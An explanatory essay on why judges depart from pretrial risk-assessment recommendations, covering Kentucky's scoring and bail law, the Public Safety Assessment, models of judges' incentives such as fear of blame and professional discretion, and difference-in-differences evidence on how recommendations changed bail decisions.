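# Why judges depart from algorithmic recommendations: professional incentives, legitimacy and the override of decision aids

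## What the tools tell a judge, and what counts as an override

Pretrial risk assessment uses statistics to estimate how an arrested person will behave if released to await trial. Courts across the United States give these estimates to the judges who decide on release. The estimate is usually a risk score, given as a number or a level such as "moderate". It rates the chance of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being rearrested before the case ends. The score often comes with a recommendation, such as "release without money bail". The judge may depart from the recommendation, and a decision that does so is an override.

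Judges often override risk tools. In a lawsuit over cash bail in Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges had departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time (Garrett and Monahan, *Judging Risk*, 2020). Garrett and Monahan write that risk tools are now used at every stage of American criminal justice, from policing and bail to sentencing, prison and parole. Virginia, for instance, scores people convicted of drug and property offences to identify those a judge might safely keep out of prison. States have made the tools' recommendations advisory, so judges still have discretion to decide each case.

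Much of the research concerns bail, which judges decide in minutes and with a fairly clear legal aim. They are meant to set the lowest bail that will bring the person back to court and keep the public safe.

### From the jail to the judge

In law, bail means all the terms on which an arrested person may leave jail before trial, not just the sum of money that people usually mean by the word. A judge can release someone on a promise to return, or add conditions such as regular check-ins, an order to stay away from a victim, or an electronic ankle monitor. The judge can also set money bail, which must be paid before release, or order detention outright. A person who cannot pay stays in jail, so setting money bail can have the same effect as ordering detention. When the Civic Federation (2022) observed bond hearings in Cook County, which includes Chicago, judges ordered detention in only 6 percent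 of cases but required a deposit of a tenth of the bond in 66 percent. Illinois abolished money bail in September 2023.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) documents Kentucky's routine in unusual detail. Suppose that in 2012 police book a 21-year-old man into a Kentucky jail for a theft below the three most serious classes of felony. A pretrial services officer, an administrative employee of the court, interviews him and works through twelve yes-or-no questions. One is whether he has lived at a local address for the past year. The officer can answer yes only if at least five people, reached through the man's own phone, confirm it. They do, so he gets no points. He gets one point for having no job or other means of support, seven for another pending case, two for a misdemeanor conviction, and two for missing a court date last year. His total is 12 out of a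 possible 24. Scores up to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high.

Within 24 hours of the booking, the officer telephones a judge, who decides in a few minutes. The defendant is not on the line, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charge. The judge hears the defendant's name, age and charges, an account of the incident that quotes the police report, and the risk level, "moderate", but not the score of 12. Albright based this description partly on eight sample calls on the state's website; the court data do not show what the officer and judge discussed in a given case. Under a 2011 law, the officer also passes on the state's recommendation, which is to require no money bail for low and moderate scores. A judge who disagrees has to give a reason, and "flight risk" is sufficient.

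In-person hearings, the more common arrangement elsewhere, need not take longer. Stemen and Griffin, in *Some Observations*, timed bond hearings in four Illinois counties in 2022 and found that they typically lasted 4 to 6 minutes. Judges gave no reason for 49 to 88 percent of their decisions, depending on the county. After the 2023 reform, which requires specific findings before a judge may detain anyone, median lengths for detention hearings ranged from 10 to 30 minutes, and judges always gave reasons. Illinois is an exception, though. In most places, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *More Free, More Fair, More Safe*, defendants make one brief appearance soon after arrest, sometimes without a defence lawyer.

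### What the points add up to

Kentucky replaced its own checklist in 2013 with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Arizona, New Jersey and Utah have also adopted statewide, as have many counties elsewhere. *About the Public Safety Assessment*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), reports that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the PSA from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions. APPR trains and advises courts in using the tool. The PSA does not use information about jobs or addresses. In most jurisdictions, staff look up nine factors in databases, nearly all of them about criminal record and past court attendance, and software adds the points. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand.

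The output is three separate results. Missing court and new arrest each get a score from 1 to 6, and the risk of a new violent arrest appears only as a flag, present or absent. With the points that Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out, the man in the Kentucky jail would come out like this:

| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
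|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of any kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| All other factors (none present) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total points** | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Result on the report** | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | no flag |

Had the police arrested him after his 23rd birthday, his score for new arrest would have been 4.

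Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods rather than the machine learning that the word "algorithm" now suggests. The PSA's weights, for example, appear to come from a logistic regression (a standard method for estimating how much each factor shifts the odds of an outcome), rounded to whole numbers. The only exception they could identify in use is a system at Pennsylvania's parole board. Sources disagree about COMPAS, a well-known commercial tool whose owner publishes little about how it works. Albright calls it a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite reconstructions in which it behaves much like a simple weighted sum. The reconstructions are better evidence than the tool's reputation, but they are still inferences by outsiders.

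Most validation studies of the checklists report the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who failed before trial had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. AUCs for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, range from 0.64 to 0.73, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report from the systematic review by Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*. The scores therefore put roughly three in ten such pairs in the wrong order, counting each tie as half an error. AUCs for sentencing tools range more widely, from 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies.

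That is real predictive power, but it still leaves a great deal of error in individual cases. AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. It does not measure calibration, which is whether people with a predicted 10 percent risk in fact fail about 10 percent of the time, and few validation studies report that. A judge who hears "moderate" learns that the man is riskier than someone labelled "low", but not by how much.

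### From a score to a recommendation

Even a perfect ranking of people by risk would not determine how many to release. Somebody has to choose the score at which the advice changes, weighing the harm of jailing people who would have caused no trouble against the harm of releasing some who will.

Kentucky's legislature set the cut-off at 14 points. Ninety percent of cases fell below it, and in those cases judges were advised to set no money bail. Before the law, judges had set no money bail in 32 percent of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points would have matched existing practice. A defendant with 12 points is recommended for release under the 14-point cut-off but not under the 4-point one, although the prediction about him is the same.

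The PSA leaves this step out altogether. It produces scores and recommends nothing. Each jurisdiction writes its own "release conditions matrix", a grid that pairs the score for missing court with the score for new arrest and assigns each combination a level of supervision. The City of New Orleans, for one, sorts defendants into five risk levels this way and moves anyone with a violence flag up by one. Local officials have to draw up the first version partly in the dark, because they cannot know how often people with a given score will fail in their own county until they have used the tool there, as Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges. (In the places where researchers developed the tool, about 90 percent of people with the lowest scores succeeded.)

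A 30-year-old with a clean record who is accused of a grave violent crime gets the lowest possible score on both scales and no violence flag. Many jurisdictions therefore add a note suggesting that the judge consider stricter terms for such serious charges. The guide describes this practice without objection, but Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* rejects automatic increases on the ground that they undermine the research behind the tool. It also says that no matrix should recommend detention, since the grid is for people the judge has already decided to release. However, a sample matrix from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, attaches a presumption of detention to violent felonies. The same strict decision about the same defendant can therefore count as an override in one county but follow the recommendation in another.

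### Counting overrides

A harsh override is stricter than the recommendation, as when a judge sets money bail for someone the tool recommended releasing without it. A lenient override is milder than the recommendation. Some researchers use "override" only for harsh departures and call lenient ones "underrides". Adherence is the share of cases in which the judge follows the recommendation.

The override rate is a poor measure of how much judges distrust a tool unless the cut-off is known. If a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and the tool recommends release for 90, at least 30 of the judge's decisions are overrides, even if the judge and the tool rank the defendants' risk in the same order. If the cut-off is moved so that the tool recommends release for 60, the same decisions by the judge may include no overrides.

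A little algebra makes the point general. Let *R* be the number of people recommended for release and *A* the number whom judges actually release, with *h* harsh and *l* lenient overrides. Each harsh override takes one person away from the number released and each lenient one adds a person, so $h - l = R - A$. It follows that

$$h + l = |R - A| + 2\min(h, l).$$

The gap between *R* and *A* is a disagreement about how many people to release, and any remaining disagreement is about which people. In the example with 60 and 60, the gap is zero, but the judge and the tool could still disagree about up to 80 people, if the judge released all 40 whom the tool would hold and held 40 of the 60 whom it would release.

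Splitting overrides in this way changes how real figures look. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) followed 8,486 defendants in a large southeastern county and found that judges adhered to the recommendation in 53 percent of cases. Most of the overrides came from a difference in how many people to release. Pretrial officers recommended release for only 1,867 people, while judges released 5,150, which made at least 3,283 overrides unavoidable. Judges made 3,987 overrides in total (3,635 lenient and 352 harsh), so disagreement about which people to release accounts for the other 704, about 8 percent of all cases. The judges were also not strictly overriding the tool, because the county's matrix contained no recommendation to detain. The officers added that recommendation themselves, for 78 percent of defendants.

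The direction of overrides also depends on the cut-off. Earlier studies cited by Bechtel and colleagues found that officials who depart from a tool are usually stricter than advised, the reverse of the pattern in this county. Under Kentucky's law, the only advice was leniency, and high scores came with no advice, so any override was necessarily harsher than advised.

Sometimes there is no recommendation to override. Volunteers from a coalition of Illinois advocacy groups watched detention hearings in Chicago in the spring of 2025. *Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges jailed or electronically monitored 80.4 percent of the defendants with low PSA scores. That would be about 41 of 51 people, based on the 167 hearings reported in WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026). The coalition concludes that judges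 do not appear to take the scores into account. The chief judge's office replied that the law sets no quota for detention or release and that judges were using the discretion it gives them.

The sample cannot settle that dispute because it contains only cases in which a prosecutor had asked for detention, leaving out low scorers whom nobody sought to jail. Illinois judges also have to rule on matters that no PSA score covers, such as the strength of the evidence of guilt. The figure does suggest that a low score offers little protection once a prosecutor wants someone held, but it does not measure how often judges override the PSA.

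Courts adopted these tools to reduce judges' errors of prediction, hoping to release more people without more missed hearings or new crimes. Yet even a tool that predicts better than judges do can change very little if they disregard it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that the effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions have so far been modest at most. Judges are free to ignore the advice, and whether that is a loss depends on why they do it. The judge on the telephone in Kentucky may have noticed something in the police report that the tool's twelve questions leave out, or may only be worried about who will get the blame.

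## Rival explanations of why judges depart

Suppose the Kentucky judge is told that a man's risk is "moderate" and that the state advises requiring no money, but she sets bail at $500 anyway. The court record will show a harsh override and perhaps the words "flight risk", but these don't establish her real reason. She may know something the checklist leaves out, or she may have misread the case. She may want bail to serve a purpose other than getting the man back to court and keeping the public safe. She may be worried about what the local paper will print if he robs someone. Or she may object to letting a formula decide, either because she sees deciding as her job or because she thinks the man is owed a decision based on his individual case.

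One judge can act on several of these motives, but they have different implications for who gets an override, how those people would behave if released, and what would make the judge stop overriding.

### Private information

The best-known defence of overriding a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who mostly argued for formulas. His 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared forecasts that experts make in their heads with those a fixed rule computes from the same facts. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells Meehl's example of Professor Glotz. An actuarial table gives Glotz a 90 percent chance of going to the movies on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg would lower the forecast to nearly zero, while the table still gives 90 percent because it doesn't account for broken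 legs.

In court, the equivalent of Meehl's broken leg would be private information, which a judge may take into account but a tool does not record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of a defendant's remorse and a gang tattoo. Bail judges have a better claim to such knowledge than Meehl's experts did, because Meehl assumed that the expert and the formula worked from the same data, whereas a judge usually gets an account of the incident as well as the score.

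Given the same data, formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess rated men who came before the Illinois parole board on 21 factors, gave one point for each favourable answer, and compared the totals with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85 and 80 percent of the time for the psychiatrists and 86 percent for Burgess's count. Predictions of a violation were right 30 and 51 percent of the time for the psychiatrists and 51 percent for the count. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the count had to classify everybody. Recht also cites a meta-analysis from 2000 of 136 such comparisons. The mechanical method was clearly better in 46 percent of them, the two were about level in 48 percent, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6 percent.

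Recht argues that this result is nearly inevitable once everyone agrees to score forecasts by their average. Some arithmetic helps to show why. Take 100 defendants with identical answers on a checklist, 20 of whom would fail if released. A rule that sees only the checklist has to treat them all alike, and it does best by predicting success for everyone, which is right 80 times. Now let a judge pick out *k* of them as likely failures, and let *s* be the share of those *k* who really would fail. The number of correct forecasts becomes

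$$80 + k(2s - 1).$$

If the judge picks 20 people no better than at random, *s* is 0.2 and she gets 68 right, 12 fewer than the rule. She beats the rule only if more than half of the people she picks would fail. In a group where one in five fails, she therefore needs a clue strong enough to push someone's risk above 50 percent. A broken leg is that kind of clue, but a sullen manner on a video screen probably is not. (The bar moves if a court counts one kind of error as worse than the other, but there is always a bar.)

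Meehl accepted that experts might notice things a formula could not, and asked only that someone count how often their hunches were right. If private information explains judges' overrides, people who get a harsh override should fail more often, if released, than others with the same score, and people who get a lenient override should fail less often. Judges should also override less when they have less information, for instance in hearings held by telephone rather than face to face.

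### Error and noise

The same extra facts can make a judge's forecast worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as $f(X)$, where *X* is the recorded information, and the judge's as $g(X, U, \varepsilon)$. *U* is what only the judge can see, and *ε* is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. The judge takes in *U* and *ε* together. A tattoo might be either, and an override based on noise may feel the same to the judge as one based on insight, so asking judges why they departed will not separate the two.

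Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges who predicted poorly gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak sign of misconduct, and too little to aggravating risk factors, which were strong signs. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, even though that arrest gives almost no information about the next defendant.

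If overrides are mostly noise, defendants whose recommendations are overridden should behave no differently from others with the same score. Judges should also disagree about whom to override, because random errors would vary from judge to judge. Feedback would normally correct such errors, but bail judges get one-sided feedback. They may learn that someone they released has been rearrested, but they never learn that someone they jailed would have stayed out of trouble, so a judge can be too strict for a whole career without finding out.

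Albright points out that fear of blame could also explain the reaction to the violent arrest. If a shocking arrest makes the public watch lenient judges more closely, leniency becomes more dangerous for the judge, who may turn stricter without misjudging anyone's risk. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to check whether every judge in the city becomes stricter, as publicity should cause, or mainly the judge who heard the case, as a vivid memory should cause.

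### Aims the tool does not measure

A judge can accept a tool's risk estimates and still depart from its recommendation, in the simplest case because she wants to release more or fewer people than the cut-off implies. To separate this preference from predictive skill, Angelova and colleagues compare the misconduct rate among the people she releases with the rate the tool would produce if it released the same number, starting with the lowest scores. If she departs only because she prefers a different release rate, the two misconduct rates will be equal. If she departs because she disagrees about who is risky, her rate will be lower than the tool's when she predicts better and higher when she predicts worse.

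Other aims affect which people a judge releases as well as how many. Age is the clearest case, because the PSA treats youth as a sign of risk, whereas courts passing sentence have long treated it as a reason for mercy. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, cite a 2019 study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac in which judges resisted harsh recommendations for young defendants and lenient ones for older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac suspected that the old sentencing norm was the cause.

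Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list retribution and deterrence among the things a judge may weigh, and these aims can also lead her to depart from a recommendation. A judge who wants to show how serious an offence is may jail a first offender with the lowest possible risk score. A more accurate tool would not change her decision, because she never doubted the prediction.

The law leaves judges less room for mercy or desert at bail than at sentencing. According to Angelova and colleagues, bail judges may consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and they may not hold a refusal to admit guilt against a defendant. Judges may not obey this rule, but it gives a bail judge who is moved by mercy or desert a good reason to write down "flight risk" instead. Her motive would still show up in court records, because her overrides would vary with age or the seriousness of the charge among defendants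 with equal scores.

### Fear of blame

Anyone can find out which judge released a man who then robs a shop, but nobody ever finds out that a jailed man would have gone home and caused no trouble. Albright bases a model of bail on this difference. The judge in the model cares only about damage to her reputation and chooses between harsh bail, which requires money, and lenient bail, which does not.

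Start with harsh bail. There is some probability, *P*(detention), that the man cannot pay and stays in jail, which costs the judge an amount *c*(detention). If he does pay, gets out and offends, the judge loses nothing, because setting bail now looks like the right call. The expected cost of being harsh is therefore

$$P(\text{detention}) \times c(\text{detention}).$$

Under lenient bail the man is certain to get out. The judge pays *c*(misconduct) if he then misses court or is rearrested, so the expected cost of being lenient is

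$$P(\text{misconduct}) \times c(\text{misconduct}).$$

The judge takes the cheaper option. She is lenient as long as the second cost is no greater than the first, which means as long as

$$P(\text{misconduct}) \le \frac{P(\text{detention}) \times c(\text{detention})}{c(\text{misconduct})}.$$

The right-hand side is the highest risk she will tolerate. In an invented example, the man has a 60 percent chance of being unable to pay, the detention cost is 1 and the misconduct cost is 5. The limit is 0.6 ÷ 5, or 0.12, so she sets money bail for anyone whose risk she puts above 12 percent.

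Now the state starts recommending release. If a released defendant commits misconduct, the judge can say she followed the official advice, which shifts some of the blame to the legislature that wrote it. Suppose this reputational cover cuts her blame for misconduct from 5 to 3. The highest risk at which she will release a defendant without money bail then rises to 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.20. For a defendant with a 15 percent risk, her expected blame falls from 0.75 to 0.45, which is below the 0.6 for harsh bail, so she now releases him without money bail. For a defendant with a 25 percent risk, it falls from 1.25 to 0.75, which is still above 0.6, so she sets money bail against the advice, a harsh override.

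Her estimate of each man's risk has not changed. This distinguishes the model from the more usual view that advice works by informing people. On that view, a recommendation that follows automatically from a risk level the judge already knows should not change her decisions, because it tells her nothing new. Kentucky's 2011 law put judges in roughly this position, which let Albright test the two views against each other.

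If bail is low enough that the man will probably pay, *P*(detention) might be 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the formula's limit falls to 0.06. Modest money bail rarely keeps anyone in jail, but it still protects the judge by looking strict if the man offends.

On this account, lenient overrides should be rare, because a judge who releases someone against advice to detain has less cover than if she had received no advice. If that raises her misconduct cost from 5 to 8, her risk limit drops to 7.5 percent, and a defendant at 10 percent whom she would otherwise have released now faces money bail. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a person given low bail went on to commit a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. Albright also cites reports that judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people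 only because the law forced them to. These are anecdotes, but they illustrate both halves of the mechanism, the blame for departing from a recommendation and the cover from following a rule.

However, the model works only if detention has some downside for the judge. Otherwise the limit is zero and she would set money bail for everybody. The starting assumption that nobody can see a wrongful detention leaves that downside unexplained. It might come from a crowded jail or the judge's own conscience, but conscience is a different motive from fear of blame.

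A second difficulty is that judges' decisions depend only on how much weight they give a new crime relative to a detention, not on why they give it that weight. A judge who weighs a new crime five times as heavily for fear of headlines will make the same decisions as one who sincerely thinks it is five times as bad. Researchers can distinguish them by changing who would be blamed for a new crime, while keeping the judges' information the same, and seeing whose decisions change. Even then, a judge might follow a legislature's advice out of deference rather than to avoid blame.

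The prediction about lenient overrides also does not fit every court. In the large southeastern county described earlier, most overrides were lenient. If judges there had feared defying advice to detain, they would have followed it more often.

### What an error costs when it goes against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess start from the opposite side. In Albright's model of Kentucky, following advice makes a mistake cheaper. In theirs, defying it makes a mistake more expensive. They describe a choice between a safe action (jail) and a risky one (release). Jailing someone who would have behaved costs $c_I$, and releasing someone who then offends costs $c_{II}$. With no advice, a decision-maker who wants to keep expected costs down releases anyone whose risk is at most

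$$p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}.$$

With costs of 1 and 5 the limit is one sixth, or about 17 percent. (It differs from the 12 percent above because here the safe choice always means jail, and jail counts as a cost only when it was unnecessary.)

The judge then bears an extra personal penalty for an error made against the advice. It is $\Delta_I$ if she needlessly jails someone the tool said to release, and $\Delta_{II}$ if she releases someone the tool said to jail and he offends. She now has two limits, depending on the recommendation:

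$$p_{\text{release}} = \frac{c_I + \Delta_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_I}, \qquad p_{\text{detain}} = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_{II}}.$$

Advice changes how risky a judge thinks the defendant is, which helps if she reads the advice correctly. It also changes how much risk she will accept, which makes her follow the tool even when she has good private information that contradicts it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the second effect can outweigh the first, so that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than no recommendation. They therefore suggest that a tool should sometimes give no recommendation in the cases where its predictions are least certain.

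The penalties could come from institutions, because a bad result draws more scrutiny when the judge departed from the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess think this scrutiny is probably lopsided because, as Albright argues, no one finds out when a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. That would make $\Delta_{II}$ large and leave $\Delta_I$ close to zero. If $\Delta_{II}$ is 4, advice to detain lowers the judge's limit from 17 to 10 percent, while advice to release leaves it at 17.

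The other source is psychological. In prospect theory, a leading account of how people make risky choices, people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain and measure both from a reference point. McLaughlin and Spiess treat the recommended action as the reference point. If losses count twice as much as gains, the limit rises to 29 percent under advice to release and falls to 9 percent under advice to detain.

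The difference between these sources matters for policy because a state that wants more people released will usually try lenient recommendations. If judges fear only the scrutiny that comes from defying harsh advice, a lenient recommendation affects them only through the information it contains. It can do more if it gives judges reputational cover, as in Albright's model, or if judges are loss averse.

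McLaughlin and Spiess treat the recommendation's extra influence as a distortion because they initially assume that judge and designer agree on how serious each kind of error is. They add that if the two disagree from the start, this influence may improve decisions. Albright's judge, who weighs press coverage instead of harm, may well be such a case.

### Defence of professional discretion

Judges could also resist a tool because it reduces their authority, even if they believe it is accurate and nobody would blame them for following or overriding it. Deciding who goes to jail is a judge's job, and a printed grid moves part of that job to statisticians and county committees. Requiring judges to explain every departure also makes them answerable to whoever drew up the grid.

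Judges may depart from recommendations to preserve their expertise, which is a more respectable motive than protecting their own authority. Recht lists the erosion of expertise and the usurpation of discretionary judgment among the natural shortcomings of algorithmic decision aids. A judge who follows scores for ten years may lose the ability to spot when one is badly wrong. Exercising judgment would then have some value even when it does not improve the decision at hand.

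Judges can resist an algorithm without openly opposing it. Albright cites ethnographic work by Angèle Christin (2017) and by Pruss (2023) on "decoupling", a gap between how people are supposed to use algorithms and how they use them in practice. The score goes into the file and the judge decides as before. Some of those decisions will differ from the recommendation and count as overrides, even though nobody rejected any advice.

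A variant of McLaughlin and Spiess's model makes the prediction sharper. In it the judge pays a flat cost *d* for any departure, whether or not it turns out to be a mistake. The limits become

$$p_{\text{release}} = \frac{c_I + d}{c_I + c_{II}}, \qquad p_{\text{detain}} = \frac{c_I - d}{c_I + c_{II}}.$$

McLaughlin and Spiess have in mind a positive *d*, such as the trouble of justifying a departure. For a judge who resents being steered, *d* is negative because she dislikes following the tool. If *d* is −0.4 and the error costs stay at 1 and 5, her limit is 10 percent when the tool recommends release and 23 percent when it recommends detention. She leans against the recommendation in either case, so she overrides some recommendations to release and some to detain. Making the advice more binding should lead her to override it more often.

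A finding that veteran judges override more than new ones would not settle much. Professional pride could explain it, but so could McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which predicts that people with less experience rely more on recommendations. A better test is to give judges a score alone and then the same score with a recommendation. Judges who want protection from blame should move towards the recommendation, while judges who are guarding their discretion should stay where they were or move away from it.

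### A decision that answers to the person

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to treating a group's statistics as an individual's odds, a step that most users of statistics take without noticing. Even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. The boy's future depends on the pattern of his own life, and "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial". Recht contrasts this with the epidemiologist Bradford Hill's reply, ten years later, to similar complaints in medicine. Hill asked how a doctor could base a treatment on what happened to other patients if every patient is unique.

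Hill seems to be right about prediction. The judge's hunch about the man in the Kentucky jail is also based on other men, but on fewer of them and with less careful records. Recht places Meehl between Hill and the opposing view, but closer to Hill.

Hill's reply does not reach the other thing courts do, however. A person facing jail can dispute the police report, explain why he missed court last year, and expect an answer. "You have 12 points" does not answer him. A judge may think that she owes him reasons drawn from his own conduct and circumstances, even if those reasons predict no better than the points do. Recht's point about averages helps to explain why evidence of accuracy may leave her cold: the averages are taken over a whole caseload, and the defendant has only his own case. (Whether people think better of a court that treats them this way is a question for research on procedural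 justice.)

The duty to answer the defendant is a good reason not to let the score decide, but it is a weaker explanation of overrides. A judge can hear the defendant, give him proper reasons and still release him as recommended. The duty leads to an override only when something he says, or something about his situation, points away from the recommendation. If the duty matters in practice, we would expect judges to depart more often when defendants appear and speak, and to give reasons specific to the case. It can explain little in Kentucky, where the defendant is not on the call and "flight risk" is a sufficient reason.

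### Telling the explanations apart

Any of the six explanations could account for a single harsh override or a high override rate. The direction of overrides is more useful for telling them apart, since fear of blame should produce harsh overrides but few lenient ones. This holds only where the cut-off would release roughly as many people as judges would release anyway.

Outcomes also help distinguish between these explanations, but only for some people. A court can check what happened after a lenient override because the person went free, but after a harsh override the person is often in jail and has no record of misconduct or good behaviour on release. Angelova and colleagues address this selection problem by using the near-random assignment of defendants to judges, some of whom release many more people than others.

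Even with good outcome data, error, other aims, blame and professional pride look alike, because none of them gives a judge special knowledge of who will fail. To tell them apart, researchers need a change in the judge's circumstances, such as new advice that contains no new information. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone applies.

| Explanation | Overrides expected | Conduct if released, compared with others who have the same score | What should change the judge's decisions |
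|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Both kinds | Worse after harsh overrides, better after lenient ones | Seeing more or less of the case |
| Error and noise | Both kinds, with judges disagreeing about whom to override | About the same | Irrelevant events, such as another defendant's violent arrest |
| Other aims | Lenient for the young, harsh for grave charges | About the same | A change in what the law allows judges to consider, but not a more accurate tool |
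| Fear of blame | Harsh ones, few lenient ones | About the same | A recommendation that shifts blame, even with no new information in it |
| Professional discretion | Both kinds | About the same | More binding advice, which should produce more overrides |
| Duty to the individual | Either kind, depending on what comes out at the hearing | Not necessarily different | Whether the defendant is present and can speak |

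## Court records from Kentucky and Virginia before and after the tools

The number of people incarcerated in Kentucky rose sharply between 2000 and 2010, and the legislature responded with House Bill 463, a law of about 150 pages that took effect on June 8, 2011. Its bail provision recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason.

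The same law made two other changes that could affect bail. From June 2011, officers had to tell the judge a defendant's risk level during the call, which had previously been optional. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, so some people who would previously have gone before a bail judge no longer did. A simple comparison of bail decisions before and after the law therefore combines the effects of all three changes.

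In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson wrote that there was virtually no evidence of how risk tools affect incarceration, crime or racial disparities, because most research dealt with what ought to happen in theory. She was the first to study what happened in Kentucky. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that release without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points after the law, but that more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016.

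She used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend before a reform and compares it with what followed. This measures the effect of the whole law, including any change in whom the police arrested. The later decline is also hard to attribute to one cause, because Kentucky replaced its checklist with the PSA midway through the period, in July 2013. The obvious explanation is that judges returned to their old habits. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that they had followed the recommendations to protect themselves, since a judge can point to a recommendation as easily in its fifth year as in its first. Perhaps some judges learned that the law protected them less than they had hoped.

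### Comparing cases with and without a recommendation

Albright tried to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effects of the rest of the law. The April 2025 version of her paper uses each defendant's first bail decision between March 18, 2011, when Kentucky last adjusted its checklist, and June 30, 2013, just before the state introduced the PSA. The formula for the risk score stayed the same throughout that period. She left out the offences for which police were supposed to stop making arrests. The court data include only the risk level, so she rebuilt each person's score from its components. She reports about 131,000 cases in the resulting dataset but lists 142,466 for her main regression.

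High-risk defendants received no recommendation before or after June 2011, which makes them a useful comparison group. If judges were becoming more lenient for some unrelated reason, such as crowded jails, these defendants should have benefited too. Albright subtracts the change in bail decisions for high-risk defendants from the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants, a method called difference-in-differences. If lenient bail had risen by 15 percentage points for defendants covered by the recommendation and by 5 for high-risk defendants, she would attribute only 10 points to the law.

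Lenient bail did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants. For other defendants, it rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 percent, an increase of roughly 50 percent. (The estimates in her regression table are slightly larger, at 16 to 17 points.) It rose at every score from 0 to 13. Among people with a score of 0, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 60 percent, and among those with a score of 13, it rose by 10 from 18 percent.

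The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if the law had not passed. They did so before June 2011, but Albright has less than three months of data from that period, which gives only limited support for the assumption. If the rate rose from 31 percent to about 46 percent, judges were still overriding the recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered.

### How much of the effect came from the recommendation

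In a second comparison, Albright includes only defendants near the cut-off. After the law, defendants who scored 13 were recommended for release and those who scored 14 were not, though their predicted risks were nearly the same. Lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it.

The risk label the judge hears also changes at that border, between "moderate" and "high", and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction jumps from around 40 to 60 percent. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points as the effect of the recommendation. This is an increase of about 40 percent, because judges gave lenient bail to only 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14.

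This evidence is not conclusive, because some judges may not have heard the risk level before June 2011. For them, the law introduced the level and the recommendation at the same time. To find out how often this happened, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label also changes but the recommendation stays the same.

| Border between risk levels | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
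|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

After the law, every judge was supposed to hear the label, and being called "low" instead of "moderate" made a difference of 9.9 points. Before the law, the difference was 7.9 points. If judges who heard the label always reacted to it in the same way, then judges heard it in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

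Call that share *w*, and let *L* be the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". The recommendation's own effect, *R*, is then the 6.2 points less whatever the label contributed in cases where judges had not heard it before:

$$R = 6.2 - (1 - w)L.$$

Before the law, the label can have produced at most the whole 6.5-point gap at the moderate–high border, so *wL* cannot exceed 6.5. If *w* is 0.8, *L* is at most 8.1 and *R* is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. That is an increase of 30 to 40 percent over the 16 percent rate of lenient bail just above the cut-off. Albright gives the same figure for marginal cases.

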